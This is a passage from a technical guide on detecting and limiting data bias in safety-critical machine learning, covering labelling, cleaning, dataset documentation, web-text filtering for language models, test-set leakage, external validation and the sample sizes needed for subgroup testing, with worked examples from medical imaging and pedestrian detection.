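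A pilot batch lets the team correct such faults with little relabelling. If two annotators label 200 images and a road-safety expert reviews what they left out, changing the instructions means relabelling only those 200, whereas after full labelling the team might have to search 100,000 images again. Once the first labels exist, developers can also run G-AUDIT, which ranks recorded attributes as possible shortcuts.

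Developers should keep each annotator's label, the version of the instructions they followed, and a note of what they could see. A radiologist who saw the patient's earlier scans may label an image differently from one who saw only that image, and nobody can tell why from the labels alone.

### Cleaning and filtering

A cleaning rule that applies equally to every record can still remove a larger share of one group than of another. Suppose a group makes up 10% of 10,000 records, and a value is missing in 40% of its records and in 10% of everyone else's. If the developers delete all incomplete records, the group's share of the dataset falls from 10% to about 7%.

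| | Group | Others | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10.0% |
| Deleted | 400 | 900 | 30.8% |
| After cleaning | 600 | 8,100 | 6.9% |

Somebody who sees only the cleaned file cannot tell whether the group was rare at the hospital or its records were deleted, and the two problems need different fixes. To restore the group to 10% of the cleaned data, the developers need 300 more complete records, which means recruiting 500 more patients at the present rate of missing values. Finding the missing value in the hospital's files for 300 of the 400 patients whose records were deleted would be cheaper, but the developers can do this only if somebody kept those records.

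Deleting incomplete records also causes a problem once the system is in use, because the hospital must still treat patients whose records are incomplete. If the pattern continues, 40% of the group's future patients will have incomplete records, compared with 10% of other patients, and the model will not have been trained on any records of that kind.

Grafberger and colleagues built mlinspect, a program that looks for such losses. It reads a developer's existing Python code and works out the sequence of operations, such as joining two tables or deleting rows. When the code runs, mlinspect counts the members of each chosen group in the output of each operation. It warns the developer if a group's share has changed by more than a set threshold.

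Their hospital example contains several ordinary-looking steps that could change the demographic makeup of the data. The code joins a table of patients to a table of medical histories, which drops patients without a matching history. It then keeps only certain counties, whose populations may be younger or older than the rest. Finally, it fills in missing race values with the most common one in the dataset, which adds people of unknown race to the majority. A count by race after that step would show fewer missing values and a larger majority, although the patients are the same.

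The code also drops the age-group column before it selects the counties, because the model will not use it as an input. After that, nobody can count age groups from the table, so mlinspect attaches the age group to each record as a hidden annotation and carries it through the remaining steps.

Whether mlinspect gives a useful warning depends on the threshold. In the worked example, the group's share fell by 3.1 percentage points, which is 31% of its original share. A threshold of 5 percentage points would not trigger a warning for that loss, or even for the complete removal of a group that started with 3% of the records. A threshold based on relative change, for example 20%, would trigger a warning in both cases. But three steps that each cut a group's share by 10% would all stay below that threshold, even though together they would reduce a 10% share to 7.3%. Developers should therefore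 compare each step with the original data as well as with the previous step.

The published tests of mlinspect measured its running time, which grew in proportion to the number of rows, but not whether developers who used it found more faults or built safer systems. The prototype covered common operations in two popular Python libraries but not yet custom functions. It also cannot track a group that nobody recorded in the data. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) say in a companion paper, *mlinspect*, that bias detection cannot be fully automated, although software can help locate particular kinds of data problems.

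*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) describes storing a record of each operation so that a developer can compare a dataset's statistics before and after it. A spreadsheet with one row per cleaning step and one column per subgroup is a simpler version that needs no special software, and it would have shown the fall from 1,000 records to 600.

### What automated cleaning does to a model's errors

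Group counts show what cleaning removed, but not how the change affects a model. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues studied that effect in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They evaluated 26,400 models using five public datasets: two from censuses, two about credit and one about patients with heart disease. For each combination of dataset, model type and cleaning method, they compared 100 models trained on cleaned data with 100 trained on uncleaned data, and counted only statistically significant differences.

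They used two measures of fairness: the gap between groups in sensitivity (here, the share of qualifying people whom the model selects) and the gap in precision (the share of the model's selections that are correct). The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which cleaning made each measure worse or better, for groups defined by a single attribute such as sex.

| Cleaning repaired | Comparisons | Accuracy worse / better | Sensitivity gap worse / better | Precision gap worse / better |
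|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 108 | 13% / 44% | 37% / 15% | 22% / 31% |
| Outliers | 189 | 48% / 22% | 49% / 4% | 24% / 15% |
| Suspected label errors | 21 | 24% / 62% | 5% / 81% | 48% / 33% |

The sensitivity gap usually matters more for safety, because a missed patient goes untreated. Filling in missing values improved accuracy far more often than it reduced it, but widened the sensitivity gap more than twice as often as it narrowed it. A developer who chose a cleaning method by its effect on accuracy could easily leave one group worse off.

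Removing outliers had the worst record. It can be dangerous with medical data because the patients with the most extreme readings are often the most at risk. One common rule finds the range that holds the middle half of the values and flags any value more than 1.5 times that range's width above or below it. If the middle half of patients have a systolic blood pressure between 120 and 140, the rule flags readings below 90 or above 170. Replacing flagged values with the average would then change a patient's reading of 185 to about 130.

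The study is weaker evidence about medicine than its size suggests. The heart-disease dataset had no missing values, so the findings about filling them in come only from census and credit data. The researchers corrected suspected label errors in the training data but not in the test data, and nobody knew which labels were actually wrong. They also counted how often a gap grew or shrank, which does not show how many people a model would miss.

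Their results also depended on how they defined the groups. When they compared people who were advantaged on two attributes, such as white men, with people disadvantaged on both, such as Black women, filling in missing values narrowed the precision gap in 52% of comparisons and widened it in 6%. It also narrowed the sensitivity gap slightly more often than it widened it. The team examined 40 combinations of dataset, attribute, type of data error and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse. Cleaning is therefore worth doing if developers try several methods and compare the model's errors for each group.

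When a categorical value such as smoking status was missing, the most helpful repair was often to fill it with a constant that marks it as missing. This keeps the record and lets the model learn what a missing value tends to mean. But the marker can also reveal group membership, which Jones and Glocker found can make labelling errors more harmful. In the worked example, the group makes up 31% of the patients with a missing value and 7% of the rest.

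A repair that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, August 2026) describes an audit that combined such markers with weights for under-represented groups. In records from 130 US hospitals, the gap between groups in the share of patients the model flagged fell from 0.206 to 0.124. But a ratio comparing the groups' error rates, where 1 means equality, fell from 0.444 to 0.291, so the errors became less equal. In a set of insurance claims, the gap in the share flagged grew from 0.693 to 0.730.

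The order of the steps can also matter. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) tested a fairness adjustment with two kinds of cleaning: removing duplicates and removing maliciously altered records. On one of its two datasets, adjusting for fairness before cleaning gave a less fair result than adjusting afterwards. Cleaning changes the proportions that the adjustment was meant to correct, so the final group count should come after the last step.

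### Documenting a dataset

Most datasets last longer than the project that created them, and later users depend on what the first team wrote down. In December 2024, STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 consensus recommendations, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

The people who prepare a dataset should explain where the data came from, whom it includes and leaves out, how attributes such as ethnicity were recorded, why values are missing and which biases they know about. Those who use it should identify the groups at risk of harm in their own application and check how well the system works for those groups. Both need to contribute because a hospital that releases scans cannot foresee every use, and a company that downloads them has no way to know why a clinic stopped recording patients'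 age.

In the worked example, a useful entry would include the drop in the group's records from 1,000 to 600 during cleaning, and the fact that one clinic's form had no space for the missing value. Writing that the data "may not represent all populations" would not help anyone repair the dataset, because the same is true of almost any dataset.

Documentation goes out of date whenever the data change. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An propose that each hospital keep a version-controlled "data contract" that gives the definition, unit, allowed values and missing-value rule for every field. Any change to the contract or the source system would trigger a new version and another audit. For example, if a laboratory switched units for a blood test, the change would be recorded in the contract before it showed up as strange results in a group of patients.

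A document is useful mainly because it lets somebody outside the original team ask specific questions, such as why 400 records disappeared. It cannot fill in missing data or prove that its claims are true.

### Data requirements for cars and aircraft

Safety engineers start from the accident they want to prevent and work back to the data. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, defines a life cycle for datasets. Developers derive data requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then design the dataset, build it, check it against the data requirements and maintain it after release.

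AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough, asks developers to write data requirements of four kinds. For a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

- Relevance: the images come from cameras mounted at the height and angle used on the car.
- Completeness: the images include children, wheelchair users, rain and unlit roads.
- Accuracy: each box fits the person closely and no person lacks a box.
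- Balance: each important combination has enough images, even if it is rare on the road.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as altitude, weather and runway type, and set data requirements to match. They must also be able to trace data from its origin through every operation to its final use. An investigator could then find out whether a cleaning rule had removed data from foggy approaches to a runway.

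Hospitals can copy the written requirements and traceability more easily than they can fill gaps in their data. A car maker that lacks images of children at night can hire actors and close a road, but a hospital that lacks scans from young women with a rare cancer has to wait for patients or find other hospitals that have such scans. Hospitals therefore have more reason to catch shortages during collection.

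These frameworks rest on engineering judgement and experience with other safety-critical parts, not on experiments that compared accident rates with and without them. They also depend on someone listing the relevant conditions. If nobody thinks of sun glare, a dataset with no examples of it can meet every requirement.

### The argument for checking early

The case for early checks rests on the premises that information lost early cannot be recovered, that repairs take more work later, and that the bias lies in the data.

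Nobody can recover information that was never recorded. A test that no doctor ordered has no result, and a merged label does not show who disagreed. But developers can reverse cleaning if they keep the original data. These are reasons to check early and to never overwrite the raw files, though keeping the raw files often takes less work.

Repair costs rise during recruitment, as the example of the 500 patients showed. They rise less when cleaning a small table, because a developer can change one line of code and train again within minutes. Early repairs can also waste money. Paying to balance the ages of patients would not have helped the chest X-ray models that Alloula and colleagues studied. Grafberger and colleagues argue that developers should detect and correct bias as close to its source as possible. This is sensible advice for faults that clearly do harm, but their paper does not compare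 the cost of early and late repairs.

Bias can come from the data, but developers can also create it through their choice of model, even when the data are unchanged. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) argues that cleaning and combining data are often the source of algorithmic bias, and the deleted records are an example. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, made more discriminatory predictions than single trees. In experiments by Guha and colleagues, cleaning improved both fairness and accuracy in 16% of comparisons that used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and in 2% of those that used boosted trees, a more complex one.

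The way a task is defined can also add bias. The rule that compares patients only with their own age group hides sick older people even when the records are good, and the instruction to draw boxes around people who are standing or walking leaves out anyone on the ground. Ferrara also describes harm that comes from how a system connects people or places. For example, a route planner with accurate maps can still concentrate traffic on a few streets because of the shape of the road network and the goal its developers chose.

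A weaker version of the argument still holds. If some bias enters through the data, and some of the evidence is lost as development continues, developers should check for it early. But a system that passes early checks can still be unsafe, because the team can choose an unsuitable model or train it for the wrong goal.

### What only a trained model can show

Later checks can show whether a skew in the data changes the model's errors, which group counts cannot show. If a group's share falls from 10% to 6.9%, the change might have no measurable effect, or it might leave too few examples of a disease that looks different in that group. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing errors, which may take more test cases from the group than the dataset has.

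A late check can also catch faults that nobody anticipated. Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined a detector's misses and found that it missed people with straight arms, which counting men and women before training would not have revealed. ISO/IEC lists both kinds of test under verification and validation, as static testing of the data used in development and dynamic testing.

Developers can get some of this evidence before the product is finished. They can train one small model on data that has gone through a cleaning step and another on data that hasn't, then compare the cases each model misses in each group. In the worked example, one model would train on the 8,700 complete records and the other on all 10,000, with the missing values marked. If the second model finds more sick patients in the affected group and doesn't miss more in other groups, deletion was the wrong choice. A small model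 may react differently from the final one, so developers should repeat the comparison with the final model.

Early checks are best for preserving information and preventing obvious gaps, while later checks are better for deciding which remaining skews to spend money on. When the two conflict, for instance because a group is scarce in the data but its measured error rate is normal, developers should first check how many cases that error rate is based on. If the test set has only 12 sick patients from that group, a normal error rate is very weak evidence that the model works well for them.

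### Text collections too large to read

Language models learn from collections of web pages, books and other text that are too large for any team to examine record by record. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, contains about 156 billion tokens (words or punctuation marks). Reading it at 300 words a minute without a break would take nearly a thousand years. People now ask these models for health advice, so a skew in the text can affect what users learn about symptoms and medicines.

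Filtering strongly shapes these collections. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, which other researchers had built from a 2019 copy of the web. One of its filters deletes any page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words, which includes "sex", so it would delete a page about how heart attack symptoms differ by sex. When the team sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 topics, only 31% fell into largely sexual topics. The other topics included science, medicine and health.

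The filter also removed pages in some dialects of English far more often than pages in others. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect.

| Dialect of the page | Removed by the word filter | Share of the finished collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

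These rates are a strong reason to change the word filter, but the filter did not cause most of the scarcity of African American English. The dialect made up only about 0.11% of the pages before the filter removed any, based on a calculation from the table. The web pages in the copy, the other filters or the dialect model must account for most of the scarcity. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its guesses about longer pages may be less reliable.

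The word filter removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. One would expect this from a rule that rejects a whole page for a single word. The rule is especially likely to remove long medical articles.

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Documenting the removed text is unusual and probably the most useful of the three, because that text cannot appear in any count of the finished collection. Documenting where the text came from can expose geographic gaps. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures understate how much people in India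 and Nigeria write, but they still suggest that the collection may contain little advice on local diseases and medicines.

Sampling is a practical way to check such a collection, and it works well for common problems. But a random sample of 10,000 pages from C4 would contain only about 7 in African American English, too few to judge their medical content. A reader who finds no dangerous medical advice in 3,000 random pages can be fairly confident that it appears on fewer than 1 page in 1,000, but a collection of 365 million pages could still contain up to 365,000 pages with such advice. To study rare text, examiners have to search for it by keyword, which finds only the pages that match the keywords they choose.

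*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) searched The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, for mentions of 89 diseases near words for sex, race or ethnicity. The team counted a match when the two appeared within 50 to 250 tokens of each other. A keyword search cannot easily distinguish "white patients" from "white blood cells". The team tried software that could, but it was too slow for a collection this large.

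They then measured how likely language models found sentences stating that a disease was usual in a particular group, using ten templates. Some of the models had learned only from The Pile, so the researchers knew exactly what text lay behind them. To compare the rankings of groups, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

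Six racial or ethnic groups make 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on the order of 12 pairs and disagree on 3, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6, while identical rankings score 1. The team reports that the models' associations followed the patterns in the text, whatever the model's size or design, but often differed from real disease rates. The comparison with real rates covered only 15 of the 89 diseases, because official US figures by group were not readily available for the rest.

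Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) found a looser link in *Seeds of Stereotypes*. They searched 1.2 trillion tokens for mentions of 18 diseases and compared the results with patient cases written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Black patients were slightly overrepresented in the text about high blood pressure and greatly overrepresented in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic patients were underrepresented in the text about tuberculosis but overrepresented in GPT-4's cases. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers had to use a similar public collection. Chen and colleagues' models therefore provide better evidence about the link. Neither team changed the text and trained a new model, so neither showed that the mentions caused the associations.

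Matching how often the text mentions each racial group to that group's share of the population would be a poor goal. In passages that mentioned both a disease and a race, 46% of the racial terms referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population. Part of the excess may come from counting "black" when it means the colour, and part from writers who name a patient's race only when the patient is not white. Hansen and colleagues say there is no clear ideal distribution. Even a true association can do harm if a model exaggerates it. Lupus is much more common in women, but a model that treats it as a women's disease may fail to suggest it to a man with the symptoms.

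*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced an 89-billion-token collection of health text and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web text. The health-text models prescribed opioids, a class of strong painkillers, too readily for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Middle Eastern or North African, and too little for elderly patients. These patterns varied with the training text and the model's design, often unpredictably. Choosing medical sources therefore did not remove the problem, and nobody could have predicted these errors by reading the text alone.

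The tools that clean text for newer models are faster and cover more kinds of content, but Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025) points out that their steps and scoring thresholds are fixed before they run. Some risks then appear only when the data is used for a new purpose. A filter that worked well for a general chatbot may have removed the blunt descriptions of bodily symptoms needed by a model that gives health advice. The laboratory presents its own system as the solution, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the criticism does apply to the word filter in C4.

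For health uses, developers of language models should measure how much medical text each filter removes, by topic, dialect and country, and keep a sample of the deleted text. They should then train small models on the filtered and unfiltered data and compare how the models answer health questions. Outsiders can do little of this, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

### When to stop

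A check has little effect unless someone has decided in advance which result will stop the work. The numerical limits in this table are examples, and a team should tighten them where an error could kill someone.

| Stage | Check | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ask for each subgroup whether the label matches the harm to prevent. Set minimum counts. | Collect nothing until a clinician or road-safety expert has approved the label and the list of subgroups. |
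| Collection | Project each subgroup's final count. Compare the rates and reasons for missing values. | Pause if a projection falls clearly below its minimum, or if one group has twice the missing values of another. |
| Labelling | Have two people label a pilot batch. Compare their disagreement by subgroup and ask an expert what they left out. | Label no more until the team has corrected the instructions and repeated the pilot. |
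| Cleaning | Count each subgroup after every step. Compare it with the previous step and with the original data. | Undo a step that costs a subgroup a fifth of its share, unless a comparison of models shows no added harm. |
| Filtering web text | Compare removal rates by topic, dialect and country. Read samples of the deleted text. | Do not train on the result if a filter removes health text at twice the average rate and nobody can justify it. |
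| Release for training | Trace a random sample of records back to their sources. | Do not train if the original data are gone or the team cannot explain what it removed. |

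## Checks on validation and test data

Test data need to be examined separately because they often have the same gaps and wrong labels as the training data. When they do, testing cannot reveal the errors that result. For example, if a street dataset contains no wheelchair users, a test set drawn from it cannot show that a detector misses them.

Validation data need the same examination because developers use them to set the decision threshold, the score above which a system reports a case as positive. Suppose a model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in two groups but scores everyone in the second group half a standard deviation lower. The developers use validation data from the first group only to choose a threshold that detects 80% of sick patients. If the scores follow a bell curve, that threshold detects only 63% of sick patients in the second group. Comparing AUCs would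 not reveal the problem because the AUC is the same for both groups.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found a similar pattern when they tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. Each model used one threshold for all patients. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. At the first hospital, the median model had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At the second, the difference was 6. The researchers suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test a fix.

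### Random splits copy the skew

Developers often shuffle their data and set aside a random fifth for testing. This gives a fair estimate of how the model would do on more data from the same source, but the test set has the same gaps as the source. If 1% of 10,000 street images show night scenes, a random test set of 2,000 will contain about 20 of them. Fixing the number from each subgroup before the split keeps these counts from varying by chance, but it does not add any images to the data.

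A random split also leaves the same shortcuts in the training and test data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an influential early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A model trained on both sets did very well on new X-rays from the same two sources.

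| Test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |

The combined score is far higher than the score at either hospital because AUC compares every sick case with every healthy one. In about 73% of those pairs, the sick case came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, scored 0.861. A neural network could recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, so a pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a cue too.

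To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. A roughly tenfold difference between the hospitals raised the model's score on the combined test data but not in Indiana.

The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there is 0.745 to 0.885. The three sources also used different labeling methods, which could account for some of the difference. Reporting each hospital's score separately would have exposed much of the problem without any outside data.

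### The same patient or street in both sets

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into training. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. Suppose a patient has four X-rays and developers assign each image at random, with 70% going to training. If one of the four is in the test set, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The model may then recognise the patient's pacemaker or rib shape and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that patient. Zech and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's Mount Sinai or NIH images in the same set.

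Road footage has the same problem. A car that records ten frames a second for 20 seconds produces 200 nearly identical pictures of one street. If a random 80% go to training, about 96% of the test frames will have an adjacent frame in the training set. The test then measures how well the detector has memorized the pedestrians in the training frames. Developers should assign each drive to a single set, and preferably each neighbourhood, since two cars can film the same crossing on different days.

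Developers should split the data before copying rare cases to balance it, and they should make copies only within the training set. Otherwise, copies of one image can end up in both the training set and the validation or test set.

Developers who adapt an existing model also need to know what it was trained on. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published list of training images for RAD-DINO, a model that converts chest X-rays into numerical features. The list contained 114,625 of their 125,992 test images, or 91%. RAD-DINO had learned from those images without seeing the diagnoses, which is a milder form of leakage than training on both. The team repeated its statistical correction for the within-hospital comparisons after excluding RAD-DINO and another model pretrained on the same collections. Some public datasets contain no patient identifiers, so users cannot rule out that the same person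 appears in both the training and test sets.

Developers can also turn test data into validation data by using it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on 200 sick patients. If the versions make independent errors, the highest-scoring one will appear to have a sensitivity of about 94%. In practice, versions of a model make similar errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the chosen version still needs a test on new patients.

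### Testing at another hospital

In external testing, a shortcut may no longer predict the label because another hospital has its own scanners, patients and practices. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 27 included external testing. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

A single accuracy figure does not show which errors increased. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity in external tests, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most. In those tests, the main effect of moving a model to a new hospital was more false alarms.

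Results for all patients can also hide a weakness at one site. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes an August 2026 study of RBfracture, a commercial product for finding broken bones in X-rays. Its overall sensitivity was similar across the hospitals, at 80% to 86%, but its sensitivity for wrists and hands was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the other two. Each hospital contributed 500 patients, only some of whom had a broken wrist or hand, so chance may explain part of the difference.

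A model can score lower at another hospital even if it handles any given patient equally well. Suppose it detects 95% of cases with obvious signs and 60% of cases with faint ones at every hospital. If 80% of the sick patients at the first hospital have obvious signs, its sensitivity there is 88%. At a second hospital where only half do, it is 77.5%. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes matching outside patients to those in the development data, and reports that this can change the conclusion of an external test. Matching helps explain the drop, but the second hospital also needs the unmatched figure, because the model would still miss a larger share of its sick patients.

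The same arithmetic applies to two groups at one hospital. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose patients differ. They recommend adding comparisons that adjust for these differences, for example by weighting cases so that both groups have the same mix of obvious and faint signs. If the performance gap then disappears, a different mix of patients is a likely explanation.

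Their second warning is more serious for safety. If the way patients enter the test data depends on both their group and their illness, comparing the groups can be misleading. Suppose doctors send women for a scan only when the signs are obvious, and the test data shows a sensitivity of 95% for women and 88% for men. If half of sick women have faint signs, and the test detects 60% of those cases, its true sensitivity for women is 77.5%. Nobody can find this error from the test data, because the women with faint signs are not in it.

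### Whether fairness carries over to a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a gap between groups that has been closed on developers' own data stays closed elsewhere, as developers sometimes assume. They used six training methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and measured the gaps between groups on that hospital's X-rays and in outside collections.

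Models that ranked patients accurately in Boston tended to do so elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. The team examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute. In five, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston only weakly predicted smaller gaps elsewhere.

One model, trained in California to recognise X-rays with no disease, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. When the researchers tested it on the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, resulting in a gap of 3.2 points. A hospital that relied on the developer's comparison of the sexes would have expected almost no gap.

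Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model when no outside data are available. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, dispute the idea that removing all such information is a good goal. If a model's features have the same distribution in every group, it must flag the same share of each group. When disease rates differ, this forces errors:

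e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Here e₀ and e₁ are the two groups' error rates and π₀ and π₁ are their disease rates. Suppose 8% of men and 4% of women have a lung disease. A model that flags 4% of each group must miss at least half of the sick men. A model that flags 8% of each group must wrongly flag at least 4% of all women.

In their experiments on Dutch census records, enforcing this condition lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. A weaker condition, which aligns the groups separately among people with and without the outcome, reduced the gap to 0.03 with an AUC of 0.89. But the weaker condition can still hide real differences in disease severity between the groups.

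The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Parikh and colleagues found that most common methods don't fully remove the information, and they suspect that this partial removal produced the earlier benefits. Their X-ray experiments did not include a new hospital, so they don't refute what Yang and colleagues observed at new sites, but they do give a strong reason not to treat complete removal as a safety measure. Whichever method the developers use, a hospital still needs to compare error rates on its own patients.

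### How many cases a subgroup needs

Suppose a device detects all 50 sick patients from a subgroup. Its true miss rate could still be about 6%. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 sick patients with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two.

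Finding those patients is the hard part. If 2% of people are ill and the subgroup makes up 5% of the population, only one person in 1,000 is both ill and in the subgroup. A random sample would need about 300,000 people to include 300 of them. For the deadly condition that appears in one emergency scan in 1,000, developers would need 300,000 consecutive scans to find 300 cases among all patients, and about 6 million to find 300 in a subgroup that makes up 5% of them.

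When there are some misses, a confidence interval shows how far the true sensitivity could plausibly be from the measured one. A common approximation is

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the measured sensitivity. It fails for small samples, and with no misses it gives an interval of zero width, as if the device were certainly perfect. The Wilson interval, a more reliable formula, gives these results for the same measured sensitivity of 91.7%:

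| Sick patients | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 65% to 99% |
| 120 | 110 | 85% to 95% |
| 1,200 | 1,100 | 90% to 93% |

Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 85%, a test needs about 680 sick patients in each group.

These calculations assume that cases are independent, and several images of one patient are not. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the gap in false alarm rates expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when they resampled whole patients as when they treated every image as separate. An examiner who counts images instead of patients will therefore report gaps that are due only to chance. Likewise, 300 frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one case than to 300.

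Unlabelled data can make estimates from a small labelled sample slightly more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists with 64,740 unlabelled ones to compare a model's errors for men and women. The combined analysis suggested a possible difference in sensitivity. However, precision improved less than in the paper's example with health records, probably because age was the only additional information available about each patient.

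### Collecting extra cases on purpose

Enriched sampling means deliberately including more rare cases than a random sample would. Testing only members of the 5% subgroup reduces the number of people needed from 300,000 to 15,000. Searching hospital records for 300 members already known to have the disease is even cheaper.

Each saving may introduce bias. Searching the records finds only cases that doctors recognised, which may be the easiest to detect. Examiners should compare the added cases with ordinary patients by severity, age and scanner, and try to include people whose disease was found only later.

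Enrichment also changes the overall figures. In the worked example at the start, the smaller group supplied 5% of the sick patients, and sensitivity was 70% for that group and 96% for the others. If half the sick patients in an enriched test set come from the smaller group, the raw overall sensitivity is 83%. Weighting each group's sensitivity by its true share of sick patients gives the correct figure, 94.7%.

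The share of alarms that are correct changes even more. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 95% of alarms are correct when half the people tested are ill, but only 27% are correct when 2% are ill. An enriched test can therefore estimate sensitivity well but greatly overstate how often an alarm is correct in practice.

### Testing many subgroups

If an examiner tests 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the groups were really equal.)

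The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, is less strict than Bonferroni. It is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among all findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. The examiner sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/20. That result and all those before it count as findings. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. If no later p-value is within its limit, the first three results count as findings, compared with only the first under Bonferroni.

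Reports that give only the difference between the best and worst groups need particular care, because chance alone almost always produces some difference. With four groups of 100 sick patients each and a true sensitivity of 90% in every group, the average difference would be about 6 percentage points.

Combining hospitals can also create differences between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients and most of the Black patients came from one hospital, while most of the Asian patients came from the other, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of hospitals. However, finding no significant difference within a hospital does not prove that AUC is equal across groups. At the Boston hospital, a typical model's difference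 had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before the correction.

Strict corrections for multiple comparisons suit published claims better than decisions about safety, where overlooking a real gap can do more harm than checking a false one. A sensible compromise is to name a few high-risk subgroups in advance and collect enough cases to test each properly. For the other subgroups, a gap that appears before correction is a reason to collect more data, but developers may claim only what the corrected results support.

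### Failing groups that nobody labelled

In the checks described so far, the examiner knows which groups to compare. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) concerns groups that the labels do not distinguish. One label often covers several kinds of case, and a model can do well on the common kind but badly on a dangerous one.

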